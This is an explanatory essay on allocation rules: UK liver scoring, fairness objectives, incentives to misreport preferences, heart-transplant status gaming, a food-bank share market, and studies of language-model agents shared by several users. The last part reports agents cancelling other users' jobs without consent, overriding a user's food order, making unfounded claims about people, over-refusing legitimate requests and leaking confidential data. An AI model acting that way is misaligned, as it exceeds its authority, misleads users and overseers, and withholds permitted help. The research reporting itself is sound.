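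The group simulated 14 versions of the scheme and compared deaths, total years of life, and how often a cancer patient ranked first. The last measure concerns who should get livers, and checking it in advance was better than learning the result from three years of offers. The new estimates came with no similar correction for age.

### Deaths before and after the change

Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients survived longer after joining the list. Survival after a transplant did not worsen. Because the study compares outcomes before and after the scheme began, it cannot separate the effect of the score from that of national liver sharing, which began at the same time. Narayanan and colleagues think that national sharing, or a better measure of need, may explain the improvement.

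NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, gives a longer record. The table covers adults who joined the list for a non-urgent transplant, and each year starts on 20 March. "Died or too ill" includes people who left the list because their condition worsened, including those who moved to the super-urgent list.

| Year of joining | Transplanted within a year | Still waiting after a year | Died or too ill within a year | Died or too ill within two years |
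|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 19% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 14% | 11% | – |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 16% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 19% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 25% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 26% | 8% | 13% (first half of the year) |
| 2024/25 (first half) | 62% | 24% | 8% | – |

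Under the new scheme, 8.6% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the waiting list, compared with 10.9% before it. The yearly figures ranged from 6% to 12% under the new scheme and from 10% to 11% before it. The improvement was largest in 2018/19 and 2019/20, the two years that Allen and colleagues studied, and the worst year coincided with the pandemic.

The later figures are less impressive over two years. Among people who joined from March 2021 onwards, 11.8% had died or become too ill by then, against 12.9% before the scheme. But fewer of them had received a transplant, which would normally increase deaths. The slightly lower rate could therefore mean that the score was still directing livers to people in danger, but it could also reflect better medical care for people on the list, and the table doesn't show which.

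The review found no significant change in survival at 90 days or one year after a transplant. This eases the worry that giving priority to sicker patients would waste livers on people who soon die anyway. But the score is meant to maximise survival over five years, and neither result covers the decades that matter most to a 30-year-old.

The average benefit also doesn't show which patients were left worse off. More people now spend over a year on the list, and a patient who waits three years at home, too ill to work, counts as a success if deaths are the only measure. One person who waited that long told the patient organisations, "I wasn’t living; I was existing."

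### A lottery, a deleted factor and a software error

Some patients need a transplant for reasons that a survival score captures badly. Their conditions, called variant syndromes, include some inherited metabolic diseases and relentless itching from bile-duct disease. The scheme does not try to put their need on a common scale with that of patients in danger of dying. Instead, each time a liver becomes available to non-urgent adults, the computer randomly picks either the main list, ranked by score, with 90% probability, or the variant list, ranked by waiting time, with 10% probability.

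The percentages are meant to match each group's share of new registrations. The launch slides gave 97% and 3%. In the first ninety months, apart from the pandemic suspension, the computer assigned 4,419 livers to the main list and 491 to the variant list, a ratio of nine to one. Patients with variant syndromes made up about 7% of adult non-urgent registrations in that period, so the lottery gave them slightly more than a proportional share of offers. These patients had to be within 10 kg of the donor's weight instead of 20 kg, which reduced the number of livers they could be offered.

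On 23 May 2023, after discussions in two of the scheme's committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer, even though the factor made predictions of survival more accurate. Whether someone is in hospital depends partly on their doctors, so a weight on it could reward centres for admitting people, though this may not have been the committees' reason. The policy of October 2025 still lists hospital stays among the 16 patient characteristics, so the list alone doesn't show how much each one affects the score.

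A less deliberate change occurred on 11 September 2019, when new schemes for kidneys and pancreases went live. An untested and unapproved alteration to how the liver software ranked patients went live with them, changing how many patients appeared on the list of named offers. NHS Blood and Transplant removed it on 19 September.

### Declining a liver and disputing a score

The computer makes an offer, and a surgeon decides whether to accept it. The centre has 45 minutes to respond and can use the liver only for the patient named. If it declines, the offer passes to the next person. Declining doesn't affect the patient's score, so the patient stays high on the list for later livers. Patients who received named offers got a median of two, but 69 of them got eleven or more, and one got 34.

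Surgeons can decline a liver because it is too risky for their patient or because they want to wait for a better one. An adult programme can hold at most four accepted livers at a time, so a centre that wants a fifth has to give one back.

Doctors also regain some choices when offers are refused. Under the rules at launch, a liver moved to a "fast track", on which centres choose the recipient, after three refusals because of the donor's or the liver's condition, or after five hours of offering. In ninety months, 2,006 livers were fast-tracked and 777 led to transplants. Named offers ranked by the score led to 2,389 transplants, or 36% of all liver transplants in the UK in that period.

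A doctor cannot move a patient up the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues recount the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, whom the *Financial Times* wrote about in 2023. She discovered by accident that the score existed, then learned that no doctor could override it and that there was no way to appeal against it. A national appeals panel does consider people who fall outside the normal criteria for a transplant, but getting onto the list is of limited use to someone whose score stays too low for an offer.

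Transplant centres choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, so doctors can use them to help some patients with low scores under the formula. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, calls these livers a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in a person's twenties or thirties. But according to the current policy, these livers carry roughly double the risk of graft failure of other livers, so a young patient with a low score may have to accept a riskier organ.

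### Pressure for a new formula

The seven patient organisations set out their demands in a statement in April 2025, during a formal review of the scheme. They wanted independent experts to check the algorithm and NHS Blood and Transplant to explain it openly, because the weight of each factor was unclear to patients. They also asked NHS Blood and Transplant to reconsider the role of age and the five-year cap, now that longer records exist, and to take account of quality of life on the waiting list. In one week, 103 people signed the statement.

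The draft review accepted much of this, judging by PSC Support's reply in September. It proposed a simpler score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to UKELD. The formula would no longer use unadjusted age, and patients with certain diagnoses would receive standard "exception points". The draft also recommended an appeals process and a public score calculator.

Removing age would give younger and older patients with similar blood tests much closer scores, as the equal UKELD scores in Edinburgh suggest. But if older people die sooner than younger people with the same test results, leaving age out will lead to some additional deaths on the list in return for shorter waits among the young. Narayanan and colleagues prefer either better data or an explicit constraint on the age mix of recipients, which would at least make the intended tradeoff clear. On quality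 of life, PSC Support agrees with the review that doctors have no validated way to measure it across different liver diseases.

Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, co-wrote the *Lancet* letter about implausible scores. Speed matters to people already waiting, and PSC Support complains that changes agreed earlier went unimplemented for over five years. Until the new system has proved fair, PSC Support wants centres to keep choosing who receives livers from donors whose hearts have stopped.

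## Writing down the tradeoff and getting honest reports

Critics of the UK's liver score object both to what the formula maximises and to the patient data it uses. Any operator that overrides people's best options has to settle the same two matters, because it needs a formula for weighing one person's gain against another's loss and information from people who know their answers affect what they get.

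### Sums, products and minimums

Suppose a system can treat its three users in one of two ways. An uneven allocation gives them utilities of 10, 10 and 1, where a *utility* is a number that measures how well a person fares. An even allocation gives each of them 6. Three common objectives rank the two differently:

- The *sum* of the utilities is 21 for the uneven allocation and 18 for the even one, so the uneven one wins.
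- The *Nash product*, which multiplies the utilities, is 100 for the uneven allocation and 216 for the even one, so the even one wins.
- The *minimum*, the utility of the worst-off user, is 1 for the uneven allocation and 6 for the even one, so the even one wins again.

The mathematician John Nash derived the product in 1950 from conditions that a bargain between two people should satisfy. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, work with a family of objectives that contains all three. An *α-fair* objective maximises

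Σ *u*ⱼ^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

where *u*ⱼ is the utility of user *j* and α is zero or more. With α = 0 this is the sum. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms takes its place, and that ranks allocations in the same order as the Nash product. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the minimum.

The operator's choice of α sets how much a gain for one person counts relative to a gain for another. One more unit for a user whose utility is *u* adds *u*^(−α) to the objective, so a unit for someone at 1 counts 10^α times as much as a unit for someone at 10, which is ten times as much with α = 1 and a hundred times with α = 2. In the example, the even allocation scores higher than the uneven one once α passes about 0.48.

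### What the numbers have to mean

These rankings depend on how the operator measures utility. Adding 10 to every number, or measuring the third user's utility in units a tenth of the size, changes nothing about how anyone fares, but it can change which allocation wins. Each cell gives the uneven allocation first:

| Utilities | Sum | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 21 and 18 | 100 and 216 | 1 and 6 |
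| 10 added to every number | 51 and 48 | 4,400 and 4,096 | 11 and 16 |
| Third user's numbers times 10 | 30 and 72 | 1,000 and 2,160 | 10 and 6 |

The sum requires a common unit, so that a gain of one means the same for everybody, but the zero point can be shifted. With the Nash product, each person can have their own unit, but zero can't be arbitrary. The minimum requires only that the operator can tell who is worse off than whom, without knowing by how much. Other values of α require both a common unit and a zero that isn't arbitrary.

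Adding up minutes of travel counts a minute the same for someone out for a drive as for someone about to miss a flight, and adding up days of life counts a day of severe itching the same as a day of good health. Engineers like these measures partly because they look like common units.

The natural zero for utility in the Nash product is a baseline. For the hundred drivers on two roads, each driver's utility is the minutes saved compared with having no app. Any fixed split leaves somebody with a saving of zero, which makes the product zero. If the drivers take turns on the narrow road, each saves 15 minutes on average and the product is positive, while the sum stays the same.

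### The price of fairness

In 2011 the same three researchers introduced the *price of fairness*. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) defines it as the share of the highest possible total that an operator gives up by choosing a fair solution. In the three-user example, moving to the even allocation lowers the total from 21 to 18, so the price of fairness is 14%.

The 2011 paper also gives upper bounds on the loss in total utility. Suppose each of *n* users could reach the same highest utility if the system served them alone, and the operator can blend any two allocations. Maximising the minimum utility then lowers total utility by at most a fraction 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of its highest possible value. This limit is 25% for three users and 96% for 99.

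A data network shows how the loss can get so large. It has 50 links in a row, each able to carry one unit of traffic. Fifty local users need one link each, and 49 long-distance users need all 50 links at once. Any user alone on the network could send one unit, but a long-distance user takes capacity from every local user.

| α | Each local user gets | Each long-distance user gets | Total | Price of fairness |
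|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.0004 | 49.1 | 2% |
| 1 (Nash product) | 0.51 | 0.010 | 25.7 | 49% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 7.2 | 86% |
| No limit (minimum) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 96% |

Switching from maximizing the Nash product to maximizing the minimum doubles what the long-distance users get, from 1% of a link to 2%, but eliminates more than nine tenths of the remaining total. Even the long-distance users would probably not defend that trade if they were sometimes local users too.

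Bertsimas and colleagues work out the worst case for every α. Leaving out constant factors, the total can fall to *n*^(−α/(α + 1)) of its maximum, and the worst-off user can fall to *n*^(−1/α) of the best achievable minimum. With a hundred users, α = 1 could leave a tenth of the total and a hundredth of the best minimum, while α = 2 could leave about a twentieth and a tenth. Raising α from 1 to 2 therefore improves the guarantee to the worst-off user tenfold and only about halves the guarantee on the total, so it looks like a good trade for a cautious operator.

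Worst cases may be far from anything an operator meets, and the operator could instead choose α by trying several values on past data. But Bertsimas and colleagues see a political advantage in setting α once for all situations. In their air traffic case study, airlines compete for landing slots and would be unlikely to accept a balance that changed with each day's delays. The same seems true of most systems whose users can work out whom a given α favours.

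### How a total can burden one group

Even when a scheduling system counts everyone's minutes equally, most of the burden can fall on the same people. Clinics double-book some appointments because they expect absences. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2021) examines software that predicts which patients are likely to miss an appointment and puts them in or right after the double-booked slots. The software minimises a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the provider's overtime and idle time.

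For example, if visits last 30 minutes and two patients who each turn up 90% of the time share a slot, both come on 81% of days and one has to wait 30 minutes, which averages about 24 minutes across all days. If each turns up only half the time, the average is 7.5 minutes. The clinic therefore does best by double-booking the patients it thinks are least likely to come. But a patient from the second pair who does come will find the other there half the time, and then has an even chance of going second. That patient waits 7.5 minutes on average because of a prediction of absence that turned out wrong, while patients with a slot to themselves don't wait.

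At the large specialty clinic in the study, Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. With state-of-the-art scheduling methods, they waited about 30% longer than other patients.

Samorani and colleagues then changed the software's objective from minimising all patients' waiting time to minimising the waiting time of the racial group expected to wait longest, while still counting the provider's time. This is the minimum rule applied to groups instead of individuals. It eliminated the gap and left the combined measure of patients' waiting and the provider's time about the same, presumably because many schedules score nearly the same on that measure and the old objective did not favour the fair ones.

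Methods that did not explicitly consider race failed to achieve both fairness and low cost. A clinic that is unwilling or legally unable to use race in scheduling would therefore have to accept a worse result on one of the two. The group rule also protects only averages, so a patient of any race who is predicted to miss appointments could still get the double-booked slot at every visit. Protecting that person would take something like a loss cap on individual waits.

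### When exaggeration pays

So far we have assumed that the operator knows everyone's utilities. In practice it often has to ask people or infer their utilities from what they do, and people know how that information will be used. Which lies help them depends on the objective. If the system maximises the sum of utilities, people, or the AI agents acting for them, benefit from overstating how much they would gain. If it maximises the minimum utility, they benefit from seeming badly off. If it maximises the Nash product, multiplying every reported value by ten doesn't change the outcome, but a user who hides what they already have still gets more.

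In an *assistance game*, a machine helps one person without knowing at first what that person wants. The two share the same goal, so the person has every reason to teach the machine accurately. In the version that Fickinger and colleagues propose for several people, each person has a private reward function, which specifies how much they value each possible course of action. Each person demonstrates how they would do a task. The machine infers the reward functions from all the demonstrations and then acts to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards. Since each person cares only about their own reward, they can gain by giving a misleading demonstration.

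Suppose two people share an office, and a thermostat learns from the temperature each of them sets when alone there. One likes 20 degrees and the other 24, so the thermostat settles on the average, 22. If the second person sets it to 28 instead, the average is 24, which is what that person wants. With *N* people, a person can get their ideal temperature by demonstrating *N* times that ideal minus the sum of the other demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues show that a widely used family of learning methods can be manipulated this way because the methods match the average of the demonstrations. A computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so the calculation isn't hard enough to prevent manipulation.

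A cleverer rule can't solve the problem in general either. A rule is *straightforward* if everyone has a way of acting that is best for them whatever the others do. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that every straightforward rule allows only two outcomes, lets one person choose the outcome, or picks at random between rules of these two kinds. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem by treating demonstrations as votes.

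Some special cases avoid it. If three people shared the office, the thermostat could use the middle request instead of the average, and someone who already wanted more heat than the middle person would gain nothing by asking for 28. This works because each person has one ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. Fickinger and colleagues point out, however, that the rewards for real tasks can have many separate peaks.

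### Making a lie expensive

Gibbard's theorem treats a vote as costless, whereas people often have to live with what they demonstrate. Fickinger and colleagues therefore give each person two things to care about:

β × (reward from one's own demonstration) + (expected reward from what the machine then does)

Suppose each of the two office workers has to sit in the temperature they set during a demonstration lasting β days, and the thermostat then applies the average of their settings for one day. If discomfort is proportional to the distance from a person's ideal, each degree of exaggeration adds β units of discomfort during the demonstration and removes at most half a unit afterward. So if the demonstration lasts longer than half a day, both people do best by setting the temperature they like.

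The same logic gives the general result. Suppose every outcome is worth a whole number of points to each person, up to a maximum of *M*. A person then loses at least β points by giving a dishonest demonstration and can gain at most *M* by changing the machine's behaviour, so if β is greater than *M*, honesty is best under any rule. If values don't have to be whole numbers, β must exceed *M* divided by the smallest gap between someone's best option and a worse one. People who are nearly indifferent lose very little by lying, so the β needed to stop them can be very large.

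A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people voting on three options, where each voter's utilities add up to 1 and a random draw breaks ties. Suppose two people have voted for different options, neither of which is the third voter's favourite. An honest vote then creates a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while a vote for the third voter's second choice makes it win. Lying is therefore better whenever the second choice is worth more than 1/3. Someone with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would gain 0.07 by lying. But if they also have to live with the option they vote for, and this counts as much as the final result (β = 1), lying also loses them 0.1, so they vote honestly. The share of possible utilities for which lying is better falls from a third to a ninth.

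Fickinger and colleagues had studied a related "bandit" version earlier in 2020, named after slot machines with several arms. People take turns choosing among options, and the machine sees which option each person picks but not how much they enjoy it. After *T* turns each, the machine counts each person's most frequent choice as a vote and makes one final choice. If someone's best option is worth 0.5 and the next best 0.4, they can mislead the machine only by picking a worse option at least half the time, which loses them at least 0.1 × *T*/2. The final choice is worth at most 0.5 to them, so with more than ten turns they would lose more by misleading the machine than they could gain.

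That calculation assumes the machine acts only once. If it then made a thousand choices, each person would first need more than ten thousand turns. This seriously limits the positive result, since people build such systems to use them many times. The model also assumes that people know their rewards exactly, that those rewards never change, and that everyone's utilities add up to the same total.

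Knowing each person's true favourite may also not be enough to find the option with the highest total value. If two people value three options at (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), the middle option has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would pick it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting each option take effect only the first time a person chooses it, so that people who prefer earlier rewards choose options from best to worst, revealing their ranking. Even with these rankings, the highest possible total can exceed the expected total by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

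People with similar preferences also have less reason to lie, although the evidence is one simulated example, not a theorem. In a small grid world, a person did best by demonstrating honestly when their interests overlapped with another person's, but did better with a misleading path when the other person wanted something unrelated. Lying gains less when preferences are similar. In the thermostat example, someone who wants 24 degrees can gain two degrees by lying if their colleague wants 20, but only half a degree if the colleague wants 23.

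Similar tastes help when people share one outcome, such as a room's temperature, but make things worse when people compete for a scarce good. Two patients who need the same liver have opposed interests because both want it and only one can get it.

### Balloon pumps and the waiting list for hearts

Heart transplants in the United States test whether requiring evidence that is burdensome to provide keeps people honest when the stakes are very high. In October 2018 the country introduced finer urgency levels for adults waiting for a heart, based partly on how likely patients were to die on the list. Patients now qualified for Status 2, the second-highest of six levels, if they met strict blood-flow criteria and depended on an intra-aortic balloon pump, a balloon in the body's main artery that inflates and deflates in time with the heartbeat.

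Fitting a balloon pump is an invasive procedure, so it takes much more than making a claim about a patient. Yet *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of how treatment changed under the new rules, reports that the use of these pumps to support patients until a transplant rose by more than 300%. In *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy*, Chung, Anderson and colleagues found that transplant centres listed more patients than expected with balloon pumps and with requests for exceptions to the rules, and fewer on drugs that strengthen the heartbeat. Listings were 14% above expectations at Status 2 and 4% to 8% below at Statuses 3, 4 and 6. They warned that the system might not work as intended if this continued.

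The figures don't prove that doctors chose pumps to move their patients up the queue. The pumps are fairly easy to use, and some patients can walk around with one while they wait. The review mentions provider bias only as a suggested explanation. A doctor who chose a pump partly to get a patient a heart sooner might see that as loyalty to the patient. But when most centres do the same, their patients' places in the queue hardly change relative to one another, more patients bear the risks of the device, and patients at the other centres fall behind.

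In the terms of the assistance game, β was too small. The discomfort and risk of a pump are small compared with the benefit of a new heart, so a demonstration that would deter people from exaggerating about office temperature doesn't deter exaggeration here.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules, tried to change what counts as evidence. Its *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023) proposed that doctors must try drug therapy and show that it failed before a patient with a pump could qualify for Status 2. To extend the status, they would have to show that the patient could not come off the device while still on the drugs. The proposal also covered some other devices, so that centres would not switch to those instead. OPTN's board approved the change in December 2023. It is harder for doctors to fake a patient's response to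 drugs than to implant a pump, although the treating doctors still supply the evidence.

### Budgets of artificial money

Charging people in a currency that is good for nothing else can also discourage exaggeration without hurting anybody. Feeding America, a charity that distributes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, has used such a currency since 2005. Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design it, describes how it works in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

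Under Feeding America's old system, food banks waited in a queue. Their position depended on how much food they had received compared with a measure of poverty in their area. The queue met its own objective almost perfectly, since a food bank with 1% more need got 1.01% more pounds of food. But it treated all pounds as equal, and Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' stock and knew little about the rest. Feeding America offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Refusing a load didn't help, because a food bank lost its place in the queue just as if it had accepted.

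The replacement works in four steps:

1. Each food bank gets a budget of "shares" in proportion to the poverty measure.
2. Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids in shares for truckloads of food. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid.
3. Bids can be negative, down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking a load that nobody wants.
4. Every night, Feeding America hands out the shares spent that day again, in proportion to the same measure.

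A food bank that claims to need everything urgently now runs out of shares. It also has no simple way to exaggerate its overall need, because its budget depends on poverty in its area, not on what it says. Its bids reveal only which foods it wants most, and Feeding America could not have guessed these preferences. Food banks spent as many shares on one pound of cereal as on 49 pounds of fresh produce, mostly because local donors already gave them so much produce.

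Shares also avoid part of the comparison problem from the first half of this section. Nobody has to decide whether a truckload of pasta does more good in Idaho than in New York, since the budgets fix how much weight each food bank gets. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that an idealised market with divisible goods, equal budgets and values that add up produces an allocation that maximises the Nash product. Feeding America's market differs from that ideal because food comes in whole truckloads and food banks save shares for months, but the connection helps explain why such a system needs no common unit of utility.

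Because winners pay what they bid, a food bank does best by bidding somewhat less than a load is worth to it, so bids are not literally honest reports of value. Prendergast argued for charging the winner only the second-highest bid, which reduces this incentive, but other committee members preferred the clarity of paying what you bid.

In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used bidding records from 2014 to 2017 to estimate how much food banks valued each kind of load, then simulated the old queue for comparison. By this estimate, the gain from the new system was equivalent to a 32.7% increase in the quantity of food, and on average 87.9% of food banks were better off. Only 36% of the improvement came from letting food banks signal how strongly they wanted a load. Another 48% came from offering many loads at once instead of one at a time, which an operator could do without inventing a currency.

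Many food bank directors had feared that a market would favour large organisations, so the designers let smaller food banks borrow shares without interest and bid jointly for part of a truckload. They also set up a committee to hear appeals for extra shares, but nobody had used it by the time of Prendergast's article. The food banks that bought mainly cheaper foods got 66% more of those foods than before and 10% more of the expensive ones, partly because better-supplied food banks left many of their shares unspent.

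Scarcity still hurts food banks that are outbid. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) followed a food bank in Missouri that was looking for baby formula after a government shutdown disrupted the usual supply. It won a truck of snacks for 3,000 shares, but the formula went to a food bank in New York for 40,000, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account. The New York food bank was willing to give up a lot of other food for the formula, but it may have bid more because it had more shares to spend, not because babies there needed the formula more.

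Prendergast gives two reasons why artificial money suited food banks. So much food arrives every day that a bidder who loses can expect another chance soon, and the same food banks take part year after year, so saved shares keep their value. Researchers who share a computing budget every night are in a similar position. But a patient waiting for a heart would spend everything on the first suitable organ and, if outbid, might die before getting another chance to use the shares.

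## Language-model assistants shared by several users

Navigation apps, ambulance dispatchers and organ allocation services each follow an objective that somebody chose. A chat model connected to a team's shared calendar or computing account may have no such objective. It receives requests from several people in ordinary language and has to work out which to prioritize.

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to how companies train these models. A training conversation normally has one role for the operator's instructions, one for the user and one for the assistant. The model learns to continue such conversations, and further training on human ratings then pushes it towards replies that score higher on a single scale. This process doesn't separate one user's wishes from another's. None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested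 had distinct roles for different users, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into the single user role and label each with its sender.

They write the shared assistant's problem as

maximise Σ *w*ᵢ × *U*ᵢ(*a*; *C*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) over all permitted actions *a*

*U*ᵢ measures how well an action serves user *i*, who has private information *C*ᵢ and a level of authority *p*ᵢ. Someone outside the model sets the weight *w*ᵢ, which is how much that user counts. A written policy specifies which actions are permitted. It can forbid the model from telling one employee another's salary, or from satisfying a junior colleague's request when it conflicts with the boss's order. An operator could also include a loss cap in this policy.

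Giving a chief executive's wishes precedence is stricter than giving them a large weight. Under a precedence rule, no number of employees can outvote the executive. If the executive's wishes instead had a weight of 10 and each employee's a weight of 1, eleven employees who cared equally strongly could do so.

### Following a ranking and choosing one

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three kinds of task. In the first, the model gets instructions from people with different levels of authority and has to list the ones it will accept. For example, a chief executive orders a halt to a project while an engineer asks for help continuing it. The score is twice the number of instructions the model correctly accepted, divided by the sum of the number it accepted and the number it should have accepted. If a model should accept three instructions and accepts those three plus one other, it scores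 6/7, or 86%. A second score measures whether the model then carries out the instructions correctly.

The table gives percentages for six of the models. The last column comes from a separate task in which the model must find a meeting time that suits every required participant.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Arranging a meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 64.8 |
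| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 68.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 64.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 23.0 |

Conflict between users' requests made nearly every model worse at carrying out instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% when the requests were compatible to 86.8% when they clashed, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 94.5% on choosing instructions, 20 points above GPT-5.4. However, badly formatted answers get no credit, so part of that gap may come from formatting errors rather than poor judgement.

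Because this benchmark fixes every weight in advance, a high score shows that a model can follow a ranking of people, not that it would choose a good one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating their hierarchy as a recommendation, since ranking people by seniority alone can reinforce existing inequalities of power. If a director's trivial request conflicts with a junior employee's urgent one, a model that follows the ranking will wrongly put the director first.

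The remaining task concerns confidential information, which matters for overrides because the reason for turning one user down is often another user's private information. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed restricted information, with a privacy score of 99.9%, but it scored only 60.4% on helping people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful, at 84.1%, but it leaked more, and its privacy score dropped from 99.7% in the first round to 91.1% by the tenth. A user who keeps asking why they lost their slot may therefore eventually find out who got it.

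Even a model that represents only one person can fail that person when it talks to somebody else. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested agents on tasks such as selling a used car without revealing the seller's lowest acceptable price. Nine of the 13 models failed the person they represented in at most a fifth of cases. Three others failed in over half, mostly by refusing legitimate requests from that person. The methods that Li and Shi tried for improving loyalty either reduced leaks but increased refusals, or reduced refusals but increased leaks. These agents had only one person's interests to serve, whereas an assistant shared by the buyer and the seller would need a rule for dividing the gains between them.

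### One agent for everyone or one each

If a single model struggles with several users, one possible solution is to give each user a separate agent. Paliskara and colleagues tested this in four simulated settings with 77 scenarios. In each, they compared one agent that received everyone's requests with a team of agents that each served one user and could message the others.

Besides the overnight computing budget and the fully booked clinic, the settings included a software project and a group of friends placing a shared order. In the software project, four developers each want a bug fix included in a release before a deadline, but the one or two machines that test the fixes can't get through them all. The table shows the average result as a percentage of the best achievable one:

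| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

#### The computing budget

In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Each researcher describes their deadlines and what will happen if a job doesn't finish. The agents never see the values the experimenters use for scoring, so they must infer priorities from these descriptions.

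For some jobs, each additional part of the work adds less value than the one before. The first three of ten equal parts bring 63% of the job's value, and the last three bring 7%. An agent working only for one researcher would still finish all ten parts. A shared agent can stop after a few and use the remaining tokens on another researcher's first part, which helps the second researcher a lot and takes little from the first.

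Many team agents never acted, and others cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, those on Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and those on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so it may have helped the group on balance. But the agents that interfered worked for a competing user, and nobody had authorised them to decide whose job mattered more. An operator who looked only at the total score would reward this behaviour.

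Paliskara and colleagues got better results when they added a leader, an agent with no jobs of its own that was told to rank jobs by value. With a leader, the Claude teams beat the single agent in groups of four and eight users, but not in groups of sixteen.

#### The release deadline

In the software project, for any two fixes that a team included, it had put the more valuable one first in only 19% to 49% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from random ordering. The single agent got the order right at least 97% of the time.

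Paliskara and colleagues then told the agents the release manager's order of priority and had a team leader drop the last fix. The teams achieved 97% of the best possible value with either Claude model, more than the single agent had. With Opus 5, telling the agents the order worked about as well without a leader. Separate agents could evidently do the work once they were told whose request came first.

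#### The clinic

A run in the clinic counted as a success for an urgent patient if they were seen by their deadline and the routine patient they displaced got a new appointment. Each caller had their own agent, so there were between 17 and 52 agents in a morning.

The team agents were reluctant to displace anyone. When an Opus 5 team missed an urgent patient's deadline, it had usually booked the patient for a later day. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a place on a waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department. Lack of information explains only some of the missed deadlines. In half the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls, sometimes from a relative. Even in those scenarios, at least one agent ended up with all the facts in 80% of the cases that Opus 5's teams missed and 47% of those that Sonnet 5's teams missed.

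More communication didn't necessarily help. Opus 5 teams that could read shared patient notes but not message one another succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams that could exchange messages.

The most effective remedy was three extra instructions:

1. Do not send an urgent patient away with anything other than an appointment the same day.
2. Act on information about a patient even if it comes from someone else, and look up the patient's record under the caller's family name.
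3. Make the booking before the call ends.

With these instructions, the Opus 5 teams succeeded 95.3% of the time, against 84.3% for the single agent. Sonnet 5's teams reached 91.8%, against 74.2%. The comparison favors the teams because Paliskara and colleagues gave the instructions only to them, and the single agent might have improved as well. Still, the results show that agents serving one patient each can also make overrides if they have a written rule about when to move a routine patient.

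The measure also requires a new appointment for the routine patient without counting the delay or inconvenience of being moved, so its design guarantees that the first instruction is right. A real clinic would have to decide how urgent a case must be to justify moving someone who has already arranged time off work.

#### The group order

In the last setting, between four and sixteen people share a food order or split the cost of a trip, and one of them makes a special request, such as having only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

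In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent changed the order against the requesting user's wishes, for instance by removing the dish they had asked for. Agents also made unfounded claims about people in 58% of the Opus 5 team runs and 53% of the Sonnet 5 ones, according to Opus 5 itself, whose verdicts the researchers had not compared with human ones. Such claims would make it hard for a user to find out why their request had failed, though Paliskara and colleagues do not say that the claims caused the poor results.

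Many of the failures seem to have had a more mundane cause, the timing of messages. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but the message often reached it only after it had paid. The researchers reran failed cases with a block on payment until the paying agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of the cases with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% for rerunning them without the block. No user had to give up anything for this improvement.

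All four settings assume that users describe their needs honestly. An agent that ranks jobs by the consequences users report gives them a reason to exaggerate, and those who do will tend to be served ahead of those who don't.

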